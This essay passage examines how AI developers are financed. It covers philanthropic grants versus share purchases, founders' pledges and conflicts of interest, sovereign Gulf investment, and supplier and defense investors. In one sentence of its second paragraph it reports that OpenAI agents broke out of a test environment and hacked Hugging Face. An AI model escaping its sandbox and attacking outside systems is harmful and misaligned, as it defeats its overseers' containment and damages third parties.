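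A group of rich individuals could once decide whether a developer had patient owners, but a few years later the same people could hardly affect its finances. They have this influence only while nobody knows which companies will succeed. An investor who waits to see whether a developer keeps its promises will probably find that the company has grown too large for her money to make much difference.

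A philanthropist may now get more from paying outsiders to examine the developers than from buying shares in them. In November 2025 Coefficient gave about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, the same money would have bought less than 0.004% of the company. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from the evaluation group METR, who spent six days on its premises.

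Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support." He runs the main funder, so he has a reason to think so, but the claim is plausible because few profit-seeking investors want to fund an organization that investigates AI companies. Hundreds of such investors have wanted Anthropic's shares, so the grant is more likely than almost any purchase of Anthropic stock since 2023 to have supplied money that others would not have.

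### The $370 billion in AI shares

The only charitable fortune large enough to matter to a frontier developer's finances is mostly shares in frontier developers. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together had about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion, which Berger rounded up to about $40 billion. TNW points out that Berger's figure is essentially Ransohoff's model, repeated by the organization likely to benefit most from it.

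Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* gives a similar total, perhaps $400 billion, but stresses that it is uncertain because it depends on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies. In Ransohoff's own model, giving could reach nearly $100 billion a year if valuations double and donors give faster. It would fall to about $18 billion a year if valuations halved and donors gave at the same rate.

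Much of the $370 billion probably couldn't help Anthropic. A lawyer at the spring trial valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $200 billion, which would be more than half of the total. The foundation's directors are unlikely to sell OpenAI shares to support a competitor's refusal.

The rest depends largely on promises, above all the non-binding pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the seven pledges at $37.8 billion, based on Anthropic's $380 billion valuation. At the listing price in November, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so 80% of all seven holdings came to about $112 billion. The rise in the share price had almost tripled the value of the pledges in nine months.

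David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all early on, partly because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's donors to keep their word eventually. Some of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei linked the pledges to inequality and feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society."

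Anthropic itself is adding to this charitable wealth. In October it committed a 5% stake to a public benefit fund, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). That stake would have been worth about $48 billion at the May valuation. The company also took a $2 billion charge in the third quarter for a donation-matching program. Without the charge, its operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion. Reporting a loss just before a listing suggests Anthropic will accept worse-looking accounts for charity, but the charge involved no cash, so it is weak evidence that the company would give up customers.

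### How a generous owner can come to oppose a refusal

Suppose a donor owns $10 billion of a developer's shares and intends to give away 80% of them. If a refusal lowers the share price by 10%, her shares lose $1 billion in value, of which she would have kept $200 million and given $800 million to charity.

A selfish owner would weigh the refusal only against her own loss, but a donor also has to ask whether it does more good than $800 million of vaccines or safety research. The OpenAI Foundation's directors face the same dilemma. On the same assumptions, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the charities that its seven founders eventually choose about $11 billion, which is more than the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has given away in its history.

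The pledges reduce the founders' personal reasons to care about the share price without making them indifferent to it. Someone uneasy about getting richer from a risky release might feel much better about it if most of the money goes to good causes.

Tallinn's policy of spending his AI profits on safety has the same problem, although he regards his AI shares as insurance that pays out when grants matter most. TNW argues the opposite, that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinizing AI just when scrutiny looks most necessary. Which of them is right depends on why the shares fall. If AI turns out less capable than expected, safety research loses money when it is less urgent. If the shares fall because of a serious accident, or because a developer holds back a dangerous model, Tallinn has less money for grants when they matter most.

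The conflict extends to the organizations that receive the money. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, noted that the company's employees could become major donors to nonprofits that might review its safety claims. The policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a reviewer who owns no shares can still hope for a grant from shareholders.

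METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and it told Transformer that its practice has generally been stricter. But Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety and two other research groups have published no policy on gifts from developers' staff. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop frontier development, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason. Funders can turn down a campaign group for many reasons, so a single refusal is weak evidence of that motive. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, which gives it a stake in the question.

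### Would selling the shares solve the problem?

Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to deal with the conflict. Forbes reports that they moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said this would let them put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest." Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

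Moskovitz no longer gains personally when Anthropic's value rises, so the transfer removes the most obvious reason to suspect his views on the company. It also works better than a pledge because it is harder to reverse. But as long as the vehicle keeps the shares, a fall in their price still reduces the money available for grants.

A donor can remove that link only by selling. If the donor with $10 billion of shares sold three-quarters of them and bought government bonds, a 10% fall in the share price would cost her $250 million instead of $1 billion. She would also have money to offer a developer in a crisis, when she couldn't easily raise it by selling the developer's shares.

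Selling early makes a donor more independent but can greatly reduce the amount she can give. Shares worth $1 million at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation were worth about $2.4 million by May, so a donor who sold in February would have given up more than half of what she could soon have given away. Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares that February, but Transformer reports that buyers struggled to find people willing to sell. Many staff apparently thought the shares were worth more than the offered price. They may have been right, but by not selling they kept a large financial interest in the company's growth.

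Outside shareholders almost never affect a vote at Anthropic, so the usual objection to this kind of sale, that a less friendly shareholder might replace a friendly one, matters little there. The founders are in the best position to sell because they would keep their voting control. If they gave most of their stock to charities that had to sell it within a year, neither they nor the charities would have much reason to fear a lower share price after that. But large sales by founders might alarm other investors and push down the price for everyone else.

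The three remedies solve different parts of the problem. A binding pledge makes it harder for a donor to keep the money. Diversifying protects the grants from a fall in one company's value, and selling early provides that protection before the donor faces a particular decision. A donor who announced a fixed schedule of sales in advance would also avoid suspicion that she sold because she knew bad news was coming.

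### Gulf money

An investor can have huge amounts of capital and no outside backers but still have no interest in AI safety. Sovereign wealth funds are the clearest example. MGX, an investment company controlled by Abu Dhabi, joined Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the emirate's national security and intelligence chief.

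Amodei had given his reasons for accepting Gulf money in a 2025 memo to staff, which Wired obtained and The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) quotes. He conceded that the investment would benefit "dictators" and give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic. But he thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should profit from its success, and he expected "a very large benefit" from access to the capital. He dismissed the likely charge of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache" caused by commentators who didn't understand the substance.

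The Intercept makes that charge. Amodei wrote in 2024 that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate," and in May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper urging democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The paper focused on China and didn't mention the company's shareholder in Abu Dhabi, where political parties are illegal and dissidents face torture. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said the investment suggests Anthropic's arguments are more a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy. Anthropic declined to comment.

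The criticism is fair on consistency, but there is no evidence that MGX has changed a decision at Anthropic. The Intercept itself expected the stake to be small and its influence limited, because MGX invested late. But Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, put MGX's profit at about $20 billion by the listing, roughly what each co-founder's shares were worth. Like many of Anthropic's investors, MGX has also backed rival developers. It cannot outvote the founders, so its influence comes mainly from the possibility that Anthropic will want more of its money.

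Amodei's memo is unusually direct evidence that the need for capital can change what a founder will accept. Excluding Saudi Arabia from the sale of FTX's stake in 2024 cost Anthropic nothing, because the company wasn't receiving any of the proceeds. Once Anthropic needed tens of billions of dollars for itself, Amodei was willing to take money from a government of the kind he opposed. Philanthropists could not have offered him an alternative, because the February round alone was fifteen times Coefficient's 2026 budget.

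### Suppliers, Musk and defense investors

Strategic investors have no limited partners either. The chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it loans to help pay for it. On November 20 it also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Broadcom earns money as a supplier, lender and shareholder if Anthropic expands, so if Anthropic held back a model, Broadcom could lose money as a supplier and lender even if the share price later recovered.

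Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more to Anthropic on certain conditions. According to Zinner, Google's $10 billion purchase alongside the listing reduced the amount still available to $10 billion. A promise of future money could help a developer survive a refusal if the conditions didn't let the investor withdraw at that moment.

Elon Musk's case shows that a personal fortune and a declared concern about AI safety don't make an investor's behavior predictable. After falling out with OpenAI's other founders over control, he started a competitor, xAI. His company SpaceX now supplies some of Anthropic's computing power, which may give him more influence over Anthropic than a small shareholding would.

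Other investors have missions that favor military contracts. In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit that invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies in technology they can use. Andreessen Horowitz, a conventional venture firm with limited partners, has a practice called American Dynamism that backs companies it considers important to the national interest, including weapons makers. People who run such funds may sincerely believe that supplying the military makes the world safer and that developers who refuse leave soldiers with worse tools.

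A fund that accepted a lower return to strengthen national defense would be as mission-aligned as Tallinn under the usual definition. A safety-minded investor might give up $10 million to keep a restriction on military use, and the defense fund might give up as much to remove it, so the founders would still have to decide whose money to take.
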